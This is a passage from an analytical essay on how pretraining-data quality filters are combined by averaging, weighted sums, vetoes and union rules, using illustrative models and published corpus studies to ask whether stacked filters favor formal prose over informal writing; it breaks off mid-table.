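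Register is correlated with the other three. Chat messages and comments are short, often sit among menus and usernames, and deal with everyday topics, so a filter could give them low scores without responding to their style. If forum posts pass less often than encyclopedia entries, the filter could be responding to informal wording, length or leftover page elements. Separating these effects requires comparing pages that differ in register but match in cleanliness, topic and length.

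## What happens when the scores are combined

A developer who has several quality scores for each page must combine them to decide whether to keep it. The developer can add up the scores, drop any page that fails at least one filter, or keep any page that at least one filter rates highly. The same filters can treat informal writing very differently under these three rules, and a simple model helps explain why. The model's numbers are invented, so it illustrates how the rules work but does not estimate the size of the effect in any real corpus.

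### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose that filter i gives a page the score

> scoreᵢ = q + b·g + eᵢ

Here q is the quality the developer wants, g is the page's formality, and b is how strongly formality raises the score. The noise term eᵢ covers anything that affects only filter i. The rewriting experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz suggests that b is positive for the classifiers they tested.

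Every filter's score in the model includes the shared component q + b·g. Averaging k filters leaves this component unchanged. The noise terms are independent, so they partly cancel, and the noise variance falls to 1/k of its original size.

For example, suppose q and g are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and b is 0.5. If each filter has a noise variance of 0.83, any two filters correlate at 0.6.

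| Filters averaged | Noise variance | Correlation with quality | Correlation with formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

Both correlations rise, and the first stays twice the second. Averaging therefore makes the score a more reliable measure of both formality and quality, without shifting the selection toward formality at the expense of quality.

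Averaging also reduces the noise that some good informal pages need to score well. A forum post one standard deviation above average in quality but two below average in formality has a shared component of 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. An encyclopedia-style page of average quality, two standard deviations above average in formality, gets 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Noise puts the forum post ahead of the encyclopedia-style page 22% of the time with one filter, 9% with the average of three, and less than 1% with the average of ten. The random numbers in OpenAI's GPT-3 filter gave such pages a similar chance.

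### Weighted sums

Combining scores can reduce the influence of properties the developer wants, as well as that of noise. For example, a developer may add a separate score for factual accuracy, which the reference filters do not measure. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a chosen weight and adds the results, and the developer keeps only the documents whose total passes a threshold. Suppose that all the scores are standardized to have the same spread and are weighted equally.

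Start with one reference filter and one accuracy score that is unrelated to it. The filter's correlation with the shared component, its loading, is 0.775, the square root of 0.6. The total of two unrelated standardized scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the total correlates with each ingredient as follows:

> shared component: 0.775 / √2 = 0.55
>
> accuracy: 1 / √2 = 0.71

Now use three reference filters with pairwise correlations of 0.6. The variance of the total is 4 for the four scores plus 3.6 for the overlap among the three filters, which makes 7.6:

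> shared component: (3 × 0.775) / √7.6 = 0.84
>
> accuracy: 1 / √7.6 = 0.36

Accuracy still has a quarter of the weight, but it now accounts for only 13% of the variance of the total. This is double counting, in which several scores measure the same property and so give it more influence than the developer intended. With b at 0.5, the total's correlation with formality alone rises from 0.24 to 0.38, so the ranking follows formality slightly more closely than accuracy, although nobody chose formality as a criterion.

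Only part of the change comes from overlap. Adding any three scores would dilute the accuracy score, and if the three filters had been unrelated to each other, accuracy would have correlated with the total at 0.50. Overlap accounts for the rest of the fall, from 0.50 to 0.36. A developer could also average the three filters, standardize the average, and then add the accuracy score. That total would correlate at 0.64 with the shared component and 0.71 with accuracy. This approach would keep the benefit of three measurements while giving the filters together the same weight as accuracy. Later methods for decorrelating scores have the same purpose.

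The effect on a single page can be large. Suppose an accurate forum answer scores +1.5 for accuracy and −1 on each reference filter, while a polished but unreliable article scores −1.5 for accuracy and +1 on each filter. With one reference filter, the forum answer ranks higher, with a total of +0.5 against the article's −0.5. With three, the article ranks higher, with +1.5 against −1.5.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in their paper on *FIRE*, a method for combining quality ratings. They point out that adding the ratings of two correlated raters increases the weight of one dimension of quality. They used four existing raters, which score writing style, required expertise, facts and trivia, and educational value, and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the highest-rated text. Averaged over eight tests, models trained on randomly chosen text scored 47.5,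 and models trained with a single rater scored between 47.5 and 48.1. The model trained with the plain average of all four ratings scored 47.1, lower than with any single rater.

Their own method reached 50.0. It gives less weight to raters that overlap, and without that step the score fell by about 2 points. This is some of the most direct evidence that overlap matters in a real filter stack. But the method also uses comparisons by GPT-4o to convert all the ratings to a common scale, and leaving out that conversion lowered the score by 3.3 points. The plain average may therefore have failed partly because its ratings were not comparable. The test scores also don't show whether formality was what the raters had in common.

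Double counting can also happen when developers repeat good pages instead of dropping bad ones. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes training several fastText classifiers, each on a different high-quality source, and increasing the share of good documents separately for each quality signal. The stated purpose is to keep any single signal from dominating the corpus. This limits each signal's influence, but if three signals all favor encyclopedic prose, and a page is repeated more often for each of them, encyclopedic prose can still dominate.

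### Vetoes

In a weighted sum, a high accuracy score can make up for a low style score. With a veto, it can't, because the developer drops any page that fails even one filter.

Suppose that formal pages pass each filter at a rate of 0.8 and informal pages at a rate of 0.4. With one filter the gap is 2:1. If there are three filters, the result depends on how they are related within each group. They might be independent, so that among informal pages, passing one filter makes a page no more likely to pass the next. In that case the pass rates multiply:

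> formal pages: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%
>
> informal pages: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

The gap is now 8:1. If the three filters are instead identical, the second and third remove nothing more, and the gap stays at 2:1. Real filters would usually fall in between.

When the scores are summed, the more the reference filters overlap, the less the other criteria count. Adding a copy of an existing filter, for example, reduces the influence of the accuracy score. If each filter is a veto instead, greater overlap means that the extra filters reject fewer additional texts, and a copy rejects none.

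Vetoes can therefore produce a large bias even when the filters are only weakly correlated. If half of the pages in the example are formal, the pass-or-fail decisions of any two otherwise independent filters have a correlation of only about 0.17 across the whole pool. All of that correlation comes from formality, and it is enough to turn a 2:1 gap into an 8:1 gap after three filters.

A recent study gives an idea of how much such filters overlap. In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) scored 322 million documents for factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure, and kept only those above the median on all three. Independent scores would have left 12.5% of the documents and identical scores 50%, while the actual scores left 16.12%. If the scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.15, so the three filters removed nearly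 as much text as three unrelated ones would have.

However, those documents came from a version of FineWeb-Edu, so they had already passed an educational-value classifier. That filter may have removed much of the variation the three scores would otherwise have shared. The criteria also favored less bookish writing than an encyclopedia's. The instructions for lesson engagement, for example, favor an inviting tone and relatable examples. The share of documents kept cannot show whether informal pages did worse.

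In one run, Garrod and colleagues accidentally set the cutoffs at about the 42nd percentile for accuracy, the 34th for engagement and the 70th for pedagogical structure. When a document must pass every cutoff, raising the cutoff for one score gives that score more influence, much as raising its weight would in a sum. The cutoff for pedagogical structure therefore excluded more documents than either of the other two, although nobody had assigned that score a weight.

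*CuraWeb* (2026) used a single annotation model to score web documents for writing, coherence, completeness and safety. It dropped every document that fell below the cutoff on any of the four, which reduced its corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. This cut is milder than the one in the example, since 68% of the documents remained, but a complete and coherent page can still fail on its writing score alone.

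Two filters based on the same reference corpus do not always penalize the same pages. In the two settings where Weber and colleagues dropped pages with very low Wikipedia perplexity, which are the pages scored as most like Wikipedia, they also dropped pages that looked too little like those Wikipedia cites.

If the cutoffs are fixed in advance, applying filters in sequence keeps only the pages that pass every filter, and the order makes no difference. If a later filter instead keeps a set share of the pages that reach it, it removes more pages even when it is a copy of the first. For example, keeping the top half of the pages, and then the top half of those on the same score, leaves the top quarter.

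### Union rules and the amount of text kept

Under a union rule, the developer keeps a page if any one filter rates it highly. With the same pass rates and three independent filters, a page disappears only if it fails all three:

> formal pages: 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%
>
> informal pages: 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%

The union almost closes the gap, but mostly because it keeps nearly everything. In a pool that is half formal and half informal, the union keeps 88.8% of the pages, while applying the three vetoes keeps 28.8%. A developer with room for only 28.8% of the pool would have to raise the union's cutoffs.

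Comparing the rules at that budget requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. Let the scores of each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. Pass rates of 80% and 40% then imply that the average formal page is about 1.1 standard deviations above the average informal page. If the cutoffs are adjusted so that every rule keeps 28.8% of the pool, the results are:

| Rule | Formal pages kept | Informal pages kept | Gap |
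|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 46.0% | 11.6% | 4:1 |
| Union of three | 49.6% | 8.0% | 6:1 |
| Three vetoes | 51.2% | 6.4% | 8:1 |
| Sum of three | 54.0% | 3.6% | 15:1 |

A single filter already produces a gap of 4:1 at this budget, so part of the veto's 8:1 gap comes from strictness rather than from combining filters. The union's gap is also no longer smaller than a single filter's. These three filters have only formality in common, so any way of combining them detects formality better than one filter does. The sum detects it best because it uses the exact scores, while the other rules use only whether each score is above the cutoff. If the filters were identical, all four rules would give the result in the first row. If their quality judgments were also correlated within each group, the gaps would be smaller than those in the last three rows.

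A union, often described as a way to rescue pages that one filter missed, rescues informal pages only if one of the filters rates them well. Suppose one filter passed 80% of formal pages and 40% of informal ones, and a second, independent filter did the reverse. A union of the two would keep 88% of each group, while requiring pages to pass both filters would keep 32% of each. The choice of filters produces the balance, and the combination rule determines how much text remains.

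In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) keep a document if either of two fastText classifiers scores it above a cutoff. One is the DCLM classifier. For the other, their positive examples were the 10% of about a million web documents that most closely resembled training questions from nine benchmarks. When they combined the new classifier with DCLM's original cutoff, they kept a lot of text but got weaker benchmark results. So they raised the DCLM cutoff from about 0.018 to 0.025, and the combined filter then kept 26.88% of the tokens in their test sample.

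They argue that such a union beats any single classifier on both quality and the amount of text kept, "at equivalent thresholds". But at equivalent thresholds, a union always keeps at least as much text as any of its members. The fairer comparison is between whole pipelines. Theirs extracted 50 billion tokens from one crawl, compared with 40 billion for DCLM's, and had slightly better benchmark results. Their text extraction and cleaning rules also differed from DCLM's, so the union does not explain all of the improvement. The second classifier could admit some everyday writing, since the nine benchmarks include questions about social situations, but only because that writing resembles test questions.

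Other recipes contain less obvious union rules. *Nemotron-CC* takes the highest of several classifier scores, which amounts to a union when a developer applies a cutoff. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes compound rules for web pages about code, in which the hand-written conditions remove a page only if it also has a low quality score, so a page stays if it passes either test. The developers had good reason to treat technical pages differently, because they calculated that a common set of hand-written rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in their science, code and mathematics pages. They used a simple cutoff on quality scores for English and science pages, and no quality classifier for mathematics.

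Xu and colleagues provide a rare comparison of a sum with unions at an equal training budget. Using the same four raters and 20 billion training tokens, models scored 47.1 when documents were selected by their plain average rating, 47.7 when they were sampled from the merged top choices of each rater, and 47.9 when they were selected by their highest rating. These differences are small and concern benchmark performance, so they do not test the prediction that sums produce the largest gap between registers.

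### How a strict cutoff enlarges a small gap

The gap of 1.1 standard deviations in the last example was large, but a much smaller gap can matter if the developer keeps only the very top of the ranking.

Suppose that the scores of two groups follow bell curves with equal spread and averages half a standard deviation apart. Most of the two curves overlap, and plenty of pages in the lower group score above the average of the higher group. The pass rates still move apart as the cutoff rises:

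| Cutoff | Higher group | Lower group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the higher group's average | 50% | 31% | 1.6:1 |
| 1.5 standard deviations above it | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.9:1 |

The cause is the shape of the curve, which falls off faster and faster toward its end. If the two groups were equally large and a developer kept the top 10% overall, as the DCLM filter does, the developer would keep 14.2% of the higher-scoring group and 5.8% of the lower-scoring group, a ratio of 2.4 to 1.

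Combining filters widens the gap between the groups, though perhaps less than one might expect. Suppose the developer averages three such filters whose scores correlate at 0.6 within each group. Averaging reduces the spread of scores within each group but leaves the difference between the group averages unchanged, so that difference grows from 0.50 to 0.58 when measured in standard deviations. The same top 10% then contains 14.8% of the higher group and 5.2% of the lower, a ratio of 2.9:1. In this example, going from no filter to one strict filter widens the gap much more than going from one filter to three.

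A redundant filter can also do harm in a sequence with relative cutoffs, because it makes the overall selection stricter. With the groups half a standard deviation apart, keeping the top half leaves 60% of one and 40% of the other. Keeping the top half of the survivors on the same score leaves 33% and 17% of the original groups, so the gap grows from 1.5:1 to 1.9:1 although the second filter adds no information.

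### GneissWeb, a recipe that mixes the rules

Few recipes follow one rule throughout. Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, describe an unusually well-documented mixture, which IBM used to reduce FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens to about 10 trillion. After removing repeated passages, they computed four kinds of measurement for each document:

- *The DCLM classifier*, as published.
- *A second fastText classifier*, which they trained on 190,000 synthetic documents (textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles by a language model) and 10,000 web documents that another model had rated highly for educational value.
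- *A readability formula*, which adds the number of words to the number of words with three characters or fewer, and divides the total by the number of sentences. A lower result means easier text.
- *The number of tokens per character*. Extremely high or low values often indicate abnormal documents.

A document stays if it meets this condition:

> (either classifier scores it above its cutoff) AND (it is readable enough OR its tokens per character are in the normal range)

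The rule therefore keeps a document if it passes at least one of the two classifiers and at least one of the two simpler checks. It drops any document that fails both classifiers, however readable the document is.

The classifier union keeps a page if either classifier accepts it, but both favor explanation, and both learned largely from machine-written text. Of their 400,000 positive examples, about 290,000 came from language models. The stories and blog posts make the second reference corpus more varied than a set of textbooks, but a chatty page that explains nothing might still score low on both classifiers.

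The readability formula works differently, as the three versions of the bridge news show. The encyclopedia sentence has 28 words, 10 of them short, and scores 38. The forum post has 31 words, 14 of them short, in three sentences, and scores 15, so it counts as much easier to read. The voice message has 55 words, 30 of them short, but its transcript has no full stops, so the formula treats it as a single sentence and scores it 85. A readability check could therefore help offset a preference for formal prose when the text is a forum post, but add to that preference when it is a raw transcript. Because GneissWeb's rule contains an OR, the transcript could still pass on its tokens per character, provided one of the classifiers had accepted it.

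Gohari and colleagues adjusted the cutoffs of both simpler checks by topic. They found that pages on science, education, technology and medicine tend to be harder to read, so they loosened the limits for those topics to avoid losing good material. Loosening them for news and politics, business and personal finance made their models worse on benchmarks, so those topics kept the strict limits. Such exceptions can correct for a formula that suits some kinds of writing better than others. Here they help topics in which expository prose is common, while a sermon with equally long sentences would face the strict limit.

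The researchers also compared five ways of combining the same ingredients. For each one, they tuned the classifier cutoffs to keep at least 10 trillion tokens, which makes the comparison much fairer than one at fixed cutoffs. They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on three random samples of the result. The average benchmark scores, with standard deviations across the three models, were:

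| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb without further filtering | 50.74 ± 0.39 |
| Either classifier, and both simpler checks | 51.18 ± 0.53 |
| Any two of: either classifier, readability, tokens per character | 51.19 ± 0.17 |
| Either classifier, or both simpler checks | 51.06 ± 0.11 |
| Both classifiers, and either simpler check | 51.29 ± 0.05 |
| GneissWeb: either classifier, and either simpler check | 51.66 ± 0.19 |

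The last two rows differ only in whether a document must satisfy both classifiers or just one. The union, which requires just one, scored 0.37 points higher. That is encouraging for developers who don't want a single classifier to be able to reject a document, but the difference is small for sets of three models, and the other rules are practically tied. In a larger test, with models of 7 billion parameters, GneissWeb's rule scored 63.09 and the strictest rule, listed just after plain FineWeb in the table, scored 62.65. Gohari and colleagues chose the strictest rule for this test as the second best of the five, although two others have marginally higher averages in their results.

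None of these scores measures how many informal pages each rule kept. GneissWeb's rule keeps about 51% of documents, so its cutoffs are far more lenient than those of a filter that keeps 10%. If scores follow bell curves, GneissWeb's rule should therefore produce a smaller gap between registers, though this is only a model's prediction.

### When agreement is a good sign

A good argument for stacking filters is that each one measures quality imperfectly, so agreement among several is better evidence about a page than a single score. In the model, averaging three filters raises the correlation with the shared component from 0.775 to 0.90. If the shared component is mostly quality, this is a gain in reliability rather than double counting.

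*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) applies this idea to whole datasets. It treats each dataset's filtering pipeline as an independent annotator, and a document that appears in several datasets as more likely to be good. The reasoning comes from ensemble learning, where combining many models improves predictions because independent errors tend to cancel. This is sound when the errors are independent, but many pipelines borrow each other's rules. If three pipelines all require English-style punctuation, a page that meets this requirement gets credit for it three times.

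*Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) makes a similar case for vetoes. Its filter used three small annotator models, one each for the language models Gemma, Mistral and Llama, and kept a document only if all three rated it above a set percentile. The paper argues that this reduces the influence of any one annotator's bias and of the noise in its ratings. That should hold for a bias that only one annotator has and that lets bad pages in. A preference that all three learned from similar training data would be part of b·g, and requiring them to agree would not remove it.

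Giving each filter a veto also reduces wrongful acceptances but increases wrongful rejections. If three independent filters each wrongly accept 10% of bad pages and wrongly reject 10% of good ones, together they accept only 0.1% of the bad pages but reject 27% of the good ones. A developer with far more text than the model can use may accept that tradeoff, but losing 27% of the good pages is serious for a language or register with little text online.

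One argument for stacking filters is that formality and quality are probably related, since people who take the time to check their facts may also take the time to punctuate. I find this plausible for the web as a whole. Favoring formal prose could then make the selected pages more accurate on average, but it would still work against the well-informed forum post, because every filter that relies on formality would underrate it.

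How much this matters depends on b. In the model, formality makes up b² / (1 + b²) of the variance of the shared component, which is 1% if b is 0.1, 20% if b is 0.5, and 80% if b is 2. But b cannot be estimated from the agreement between the filters, because with a suitable amount of noise, filters with any of these values would correlate with each other at 0.6.

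## How far the filters agree in practice

Many of the worked examples in the previous section assumed that two filters correlate at 0.6. The few measurements of real filters range from weak to almost complete agreement. The result depends on which filters a study compares and whether it compares them on topics, pages or whole corpora.

### One Wikipedia, two rankings

*AboutMe* contains the most direct test of two filters with the same reference corpus. It rebuilt ten published filters and ran them on pages from millions of websites, sorted into 50 topics. It averaged each filter's scores within every topic, then compared the filters' topic rankings in pairs using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

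Scores from a classifier trained to tell Wikipedia from ordinary web pages had a correlation of only 0.382 with perplexity scores from a 5-gram model of Wikipedia. This fits the earlier example, in which a classifier and a perplexity filter ranked different pages first when given the company profile and the moss description. With 50 topics, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.6, so the estimate is imprecise.

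Wikipedia perplexity agreed much better with a filter that nobody designed to measure quality. Its correlation with fastText's English detector was 0.860, almost as high as the average of 0.874 among the study's four language detectors. The topics at the two ends of each ranking help explain this:

| Filter | Topics that survive best if only the top 10% of pages stay | Topics that lose most if the bottom 10% go |
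|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia classifier | research, film, music, art, law | cleaning services, homes, insurance, marketing, events |
| Wikipedia perplexity | law, research, religion, music, film | fashion, online stores, equipment, products, furniture |
| English detector | blogs, books, religion, photography, "like, love" | fashion, online stores, equipment, products, furniture |

Perplexity and the English detector rank the same five topics lowest, in the same order, but share only religion at the top. Perplexity and the Wikipedia classifier share four of their top five topics and none of their bottom five. A single correlation doesn't show where in the ranking two filters agree. The perplexity filter would be largely redundant with language detection if a developer dropped only the lowest-scoring pages, but closer to the classifier if the developer kept only the highest-scoring ones.

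The researchers read random pages from the heavily filtered topics and found that those with low English scores were mostly lists of product names and specifications. A model of encyclopedia prose would also predict such lists badly. Language identification may therefore act as a resemblance filter, although developers usually treat it as a neutral first step. Every page in the study had already scored above 0.5 on the fastText detector, the cutoff used for CCNet, so the 0.860 describes differences among pages that most pipelines would accept as English. A stricter cutoff, such as the 0.65 used for the RefinedWeb corpus, would remove some of these pages, and a later perplexity filter would tend to penalize the same kinds of page.

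All these correlations are between topic averages, so they don't show whether two filters prefer the same pages within a topic. Longer pages also scored higher on every model-based filter in the study except Wikipedia perplexity. This could make the classifiers agree more with each other and less with perplexity, regardless of how each filter scores the prose itself.

### Three classifiers and a maximum

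The developers of *Nemotron-CC* wanted classifiers that disagree, because each one might find good pages that the others miss. They built their ensemble in four steps:

1. They asked two language models, Mistral 8x22B and Nemotron-340B, to rate the educational value of the same 460,000 or so web pages that Penedo and colleagues had used for FineWeb-Edu.
2. They trained one classifier on each set of ratings and took the DCLM classifier as their third.
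3. They ranked all documents by each classifier and divided each ranking into 20 buckets, numbered 0 to 19, with about 5% of the documents in each.
4. They gave every document the highest of its three bucket numbers.

A page in buckets 3, 5 and 19 therefore gets a final score of 19. The developers left out FineWeb-Edu's own classifier for licensing reasons, since it was trained on Llama 3's ratings. They then tested how useful each bucket was for training and grouped the 20 buckets into five quality levels.

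The sizes of these levels contain some indirect evidence about agreement. If the three classifiers were identical, 5% of documents would end up in bucket 19. If they were unrelated, 14.3% would, since a document would have three separate chances. The same reasoning works at the bottom, where a document ends up in buckets 0 to 6 only if all three classifiers put it there:

| Final score | Identical classifiers | Unrelated classifiers | *Nemotron-CC* |
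|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket 19 | 5% | 14.3% | 12.6% |
| Buckets 0 to 6 | 35% | 4.3% | 9.2% |

Both results are closer to what unrelated classifiers would produce than to what identical ones would. If the scores follow bell curves and every pair of classifiers is equally correlated, the results imply a correlation between 0.3 and 0.4. The last column counts tokens, while the other two count documents. If highly rated documents are longer than average and poorly rated ones shorter, the table understates how much the classifiers agree. An average could also hide one pair that agrees closely, because two of the three classifiers were trained on ratings of the same pages for the same quality.

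### FineWeb-Edu against DCLM

In a separate comparison, the developers of *Nemotron-CC* ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one Common Crawl snapshot from 2021. About 11.4 million documents got a high rating from at least one of them:

| Rated high by | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,152,821 | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu only | 4,022,294 | 35.4% |
| DCLM only | 6,184,540 | 54.4% |

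Two strict filters overlap little even when they are closely related, so an overlap of 10.1% does not necessarily mean near-total disagreement. If two filters correlated at 0.6 and each kept its top 10%, both would keep only about 24% of the pages that at least one of them kept. If they were unrelated, the figure would be about 5%.

A better measure is how much more often DCLM accepts pages that FineWeb-Edu accepted than web pages in general. DCLM accepted 1,152,821 of the 5,175,115 documents FineWeb-Edu picked, or 22%. That is roughly twice its 11% acceptance rate for web text in general. The ratio is the same in the other direction, with FineWeb-Edu accepting 16% of DCLM's picks and 8% of web text in general. If the two filters' scores are jointly normal, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.26.

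The base rates of 11% and 8% are a weak point in this calculation because they are shares of tokens, not documents, and they pool 13 snapshots, including the 2021 one. If accepted documents are longer than average, they make up a smaller share of documents than of tokens, and the classifiers agree more than the calculation suggests. If both base rates were half as large, approval by one classifier would quadruple the chance of approval by the other, and the implied correlation would be about 0.4, still well below 0.6.

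The two classifiers also favor different websites. Only 368 domains are in the top 1,000 for both. Blogs on wordpress.com supply the most documents to each, but FineWeb-Edu's next largest source is a dictionary site, and its list also includes Britannica and Wikipedia. DCLM's list includes LiveJournal, Medium and the fan sites fandom.com and fanfiction.net. DCLM picked 64,831 documents from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, while FineWeb-Edu picked 17,853. DCLM picked only about 1.4 times as many documents overall, so its larger total doesn't explain most of this difference.

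*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that the words the DCLM classifier weights most heavily include "Why", "Answer:", "Question:" and "Describe", which are typical of the instruction data it was trained on. An encyclopedia article seldom contains "Answer:", and a textbook chapter might have it only in the exercises. This also suggests that the two classifiers differ in register as well as topic, which counts against the idea that every current filter rewards one encyclopedic style.

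### Comparing filters of different kinds

Traditional filters agree with the FineWeb-Edu classifier even less. *Nemotron-CC* measured how much text remained after applying a common set of hand-written rules and then a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia and books. Text that FineWeb-Edu rates highly fell from 127 to 104 billion tokens, or by 18.1%. All text together fell from 1,804 to 1,380 billion, so the text FineWeb-Edu does not rate highly fell by 23.9%. The traditional filters removed highly rated text at only a slightly lower rate than the rest, so *Nemotron-CC* applies them only to text its own classifiers rated lower. The count does not separate the perplexity filter's effect from that of the rules, so the rules may have caused most of the loss.

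*Data, Data Everywhere*, a paper from the same company and year, seems to contradict this result because it reports close agreement between a quality classifier and a perplexity score. However, it shows the relation in a plot, without a correlation coefficient. Its claim also concerns the two ends of the quality scale, while the classifier put most web documents in the middle.

The difference probably comes from the classifier's training data, 25,000 web documents that human annotators had labeled high, medium or low quality. Their instructions defined high-quality text as grammatical, well written, coherent and useful, with no incomplete sentences or leftover menu text. Poor capitalization, missing punctuation and profanity were marks of low quality. A perplexity model trained on edited prose responds to many of the same features, whereas FineWeb-Edu's raters scored teaching value.

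This makes the Nvidia result the best sign so far that two filters can share a preference for standard written form. An annotator following those instructions would have to mark down the unpunctuated voice message about the bridge. But the annotator would also mark down a page full of cookie notices, so the filters could agree because they both reject junk.

Dolma's rules left the three bands of likeness to Wikipedia in the same proportions (21.9%, 28.5% and 49.6%), so Soldaini and colleagues suggest that model-based filters may capture signals "orthogonal to heuristic filters". But low correlations of this kind are mostly between filters that do different jobs. A rule that counts symbols may have little in common with a Wikipedia perplexity score, but that doesn't show how two scores based on encyclopedic prose would relate to each other. Dolma has no such pair for its web text, because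 Soldaini and colleagues decided against model-based quality filters and used their classifiers there to find hateful and sexual content.

Even for the filters it does compare, an unchanged proportion is limited evidence. The punctuation rule deletes paragraphs rather than whole pages. If the bands count pages by the label they had before filtering, a page could lose its casual lines and still stay in the same band.

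### Newer comparisons

Few correlations between current classifiers have been published, apart from a table of eleven quality ratings that belongs with the methods for reducing overlap. The highest figure comes from *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), in which researchers trained quality classifiers on different language families and used them to score French pages. A classifier trained only on Nordic languages correlated with their baseline at 0.88, nearly as high as those trained on Romance languages, although the researchers had expected classifiers trained on languages distant from French to agree poorly with it.

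Shared French vocabulary cannot explain that agreement. The classifiers must be responding to something that is present across languages, possibly topic, page layout or register. Because they were built the same way, 0.88 is probably typical of near-copies of one filter, and a developer should not expect the same agreement between DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that filters are independent just because they were trained on different languages.

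In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) varied the definition of quality instead. They trained the same type of classifier once on DCLM's examples and once on FineWeb-Edu's ratings, and used each to filter French text. The DCLM version produced better models. The FineWeb-Edu version did no better than unfiltered text, perhaps because the researchers counted a rating of 2 as high quality, whereas FineWeb-Edu requires 3. Filters that use the same type of classifier can evidently behave differently because of their training labels, but benchmark results don't measure how many pages both filters kept.

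Word frequencies give indirect evidence of how far the filters agree. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* measures how far the vocabulary of a corpus is from that of various benchmarks. Compared with C4, an older web corpus filtered by rules, the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu corpora are both farther from two benchmarks about everyday situations and physical common sense. On two other benchmarks, one of them about social situations, DCLM is closer than C4 but FineWeb-Edu is farther away. Both filters therefore seem to move the corpus away from some everyday language, with FineWeb-Edu moving it further. C4 also differs from them in its crawl and its cleaning, so the classifiers may not be responsible for the whole shift.

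### How a small overlap can hide a shared taste

The low overlap between DCLM and FineWeb-Edu rules out the idea that they are the same filter, but it is compatible with a strong common preference for formal prose. To see why, imagine a pool that is half formal and half informal, and two filters that each accept 20% of the formal pages and 2% of the informal ones. Suppose they have nothing else in common, so that within each half their choices are unrelated. Each filter accepts 11% of the pool, and

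> both accept: ½ × (0.2 × 0.2) + ½ × (0.02 × 0.02) = 2.02% of the pool
>
> at least one accepts: 11% + 11% − 2.02% = 19.98%
>
> overlap: 2.02 / 19.98 = 10.1%

This happens to be exactly the overlap that *Nemotron-CC* reports. The imaginary filters disagree on nine in ten of the pages that either accepts, yet each accepts formal pages at 10 times the rate of informal ones. Keeping pages that either filter accepts would retain 36% of the formal pages and 4% of the informal ones. Keeping only pages that both accept would retain 4% and 0.04%, a ratio of 100 to 1.

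The calculated overlap would still be 10.1% if the two halves were science pages and shopping pages and neither filter selected for style. So we can't tell from the published figure whether DCLM and FineWeb-Edu both select for the same style, the same topics, or some mixture of these and other things.

It would help to separate these explanations if one checked whether, among pages of similar topic and length, those accepted by one filter are still more likely than chance to be accepted by the other. Among science pages of about 800 words, for example, overlap that came only from topic would fall to chance, while overlap that came from formality would persist because some of those pages would be articles and others forum threads. Leftover menus and spam could also make the overlap persist, so the pages would have to be equally clean. If the overlap then disappeared when only pages of the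 same register were compared, register would be its likely source.

*AboutMe* comes close to such a test. It uses regression to predict each filter's scores from topic, length and several facts about the website's creator. The part of a score that the regression fails to predict is roughly what remains after accounting for topic and length. Correlating those remainders between two filters would show whether the filters still agree, but the paper analyzes each filter separately. It acknowledges this limitation, noting that developers layer filters, and calls for future work on layered filters.

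## Which styles and whose writing score well

Studies that record facts about the writers can show more directly what a filter favors. Gururangan and colleagues scored articles from student newspapers and compared the schools that published them, while *AboutMe* scored websites whose owners had described themselves. Both studies tested filters one at a time, and the quality filters they tested predate the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers.

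### Who writes the reference corpora

A resemblance score favors people who write like the people who wrote the reference corpus. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that, although anyone can edit Wikipedia, women and people from rural areas do so less often, and a fairly small group writes most of the content. Of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most, seven are US presidents, two are major figures in Christianity, and the only woman is Queen Victoria.

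Reddit users, whose links supply WebText, were 71% male in 2016, and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In the open replica of WebText, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supply 75% of the documents, and the top sources are large British and American news outlets. Racial minorities made up 37% of the US population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff. News organizations follow style guides, which narrow the range of language further.

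The book collections are less formal. The researchers used Books3 as a reference corpus because OpenAI never identified the books it used. The most common authors in Books3 are American and British writers, especially of romance, mysteries and children's books, which contain plenty of dialogue. A filter that uses news, Wikipedia and fiction together therefore has more varied examples of good writing than one that uses only an encyclopedia, though their authors still come from a narrow part of the English-speaking world.

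These facts apply only partly to newer filters. The DCLM classifier, for example, learned from model-written answers and a Reddit forum, so the habits of Wikipedia's editors are a poor guide to its scores.

### What the GPT-3 filter made of school newspapers

Reference corpora seldom record who wrote each document. For student newspapers, however, researchers can match the school's address to census data. Gururangan and colleagues downloaded 1.95 million articles from school sites that shared a website template. They kept only articles from 2010 to 2019 in high school newspapers with at least 100 articles, which left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools. They scored each article with their rebuilt GPT-3 filter. Its scores run from 0 to 1 but are easier to read as points out of 100.

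The student articles tended to score below professional news, as one would expect from a filter trained on professional news. A profile of a graduating student, who answered questions about plans and memories and gave advice to younger students, scored 0.1 points, while a report on the football player Colin Kaepernick's Nike advertisement scored 99.

Those two articles differ in topic, format and tone. To separate the effects of these features, the researchers fitted a regression to 10,000 opinion pieces. A regression estimates how the score changes with one feature while the others stay the same.

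| Feature of the opinion piece | Change in score |
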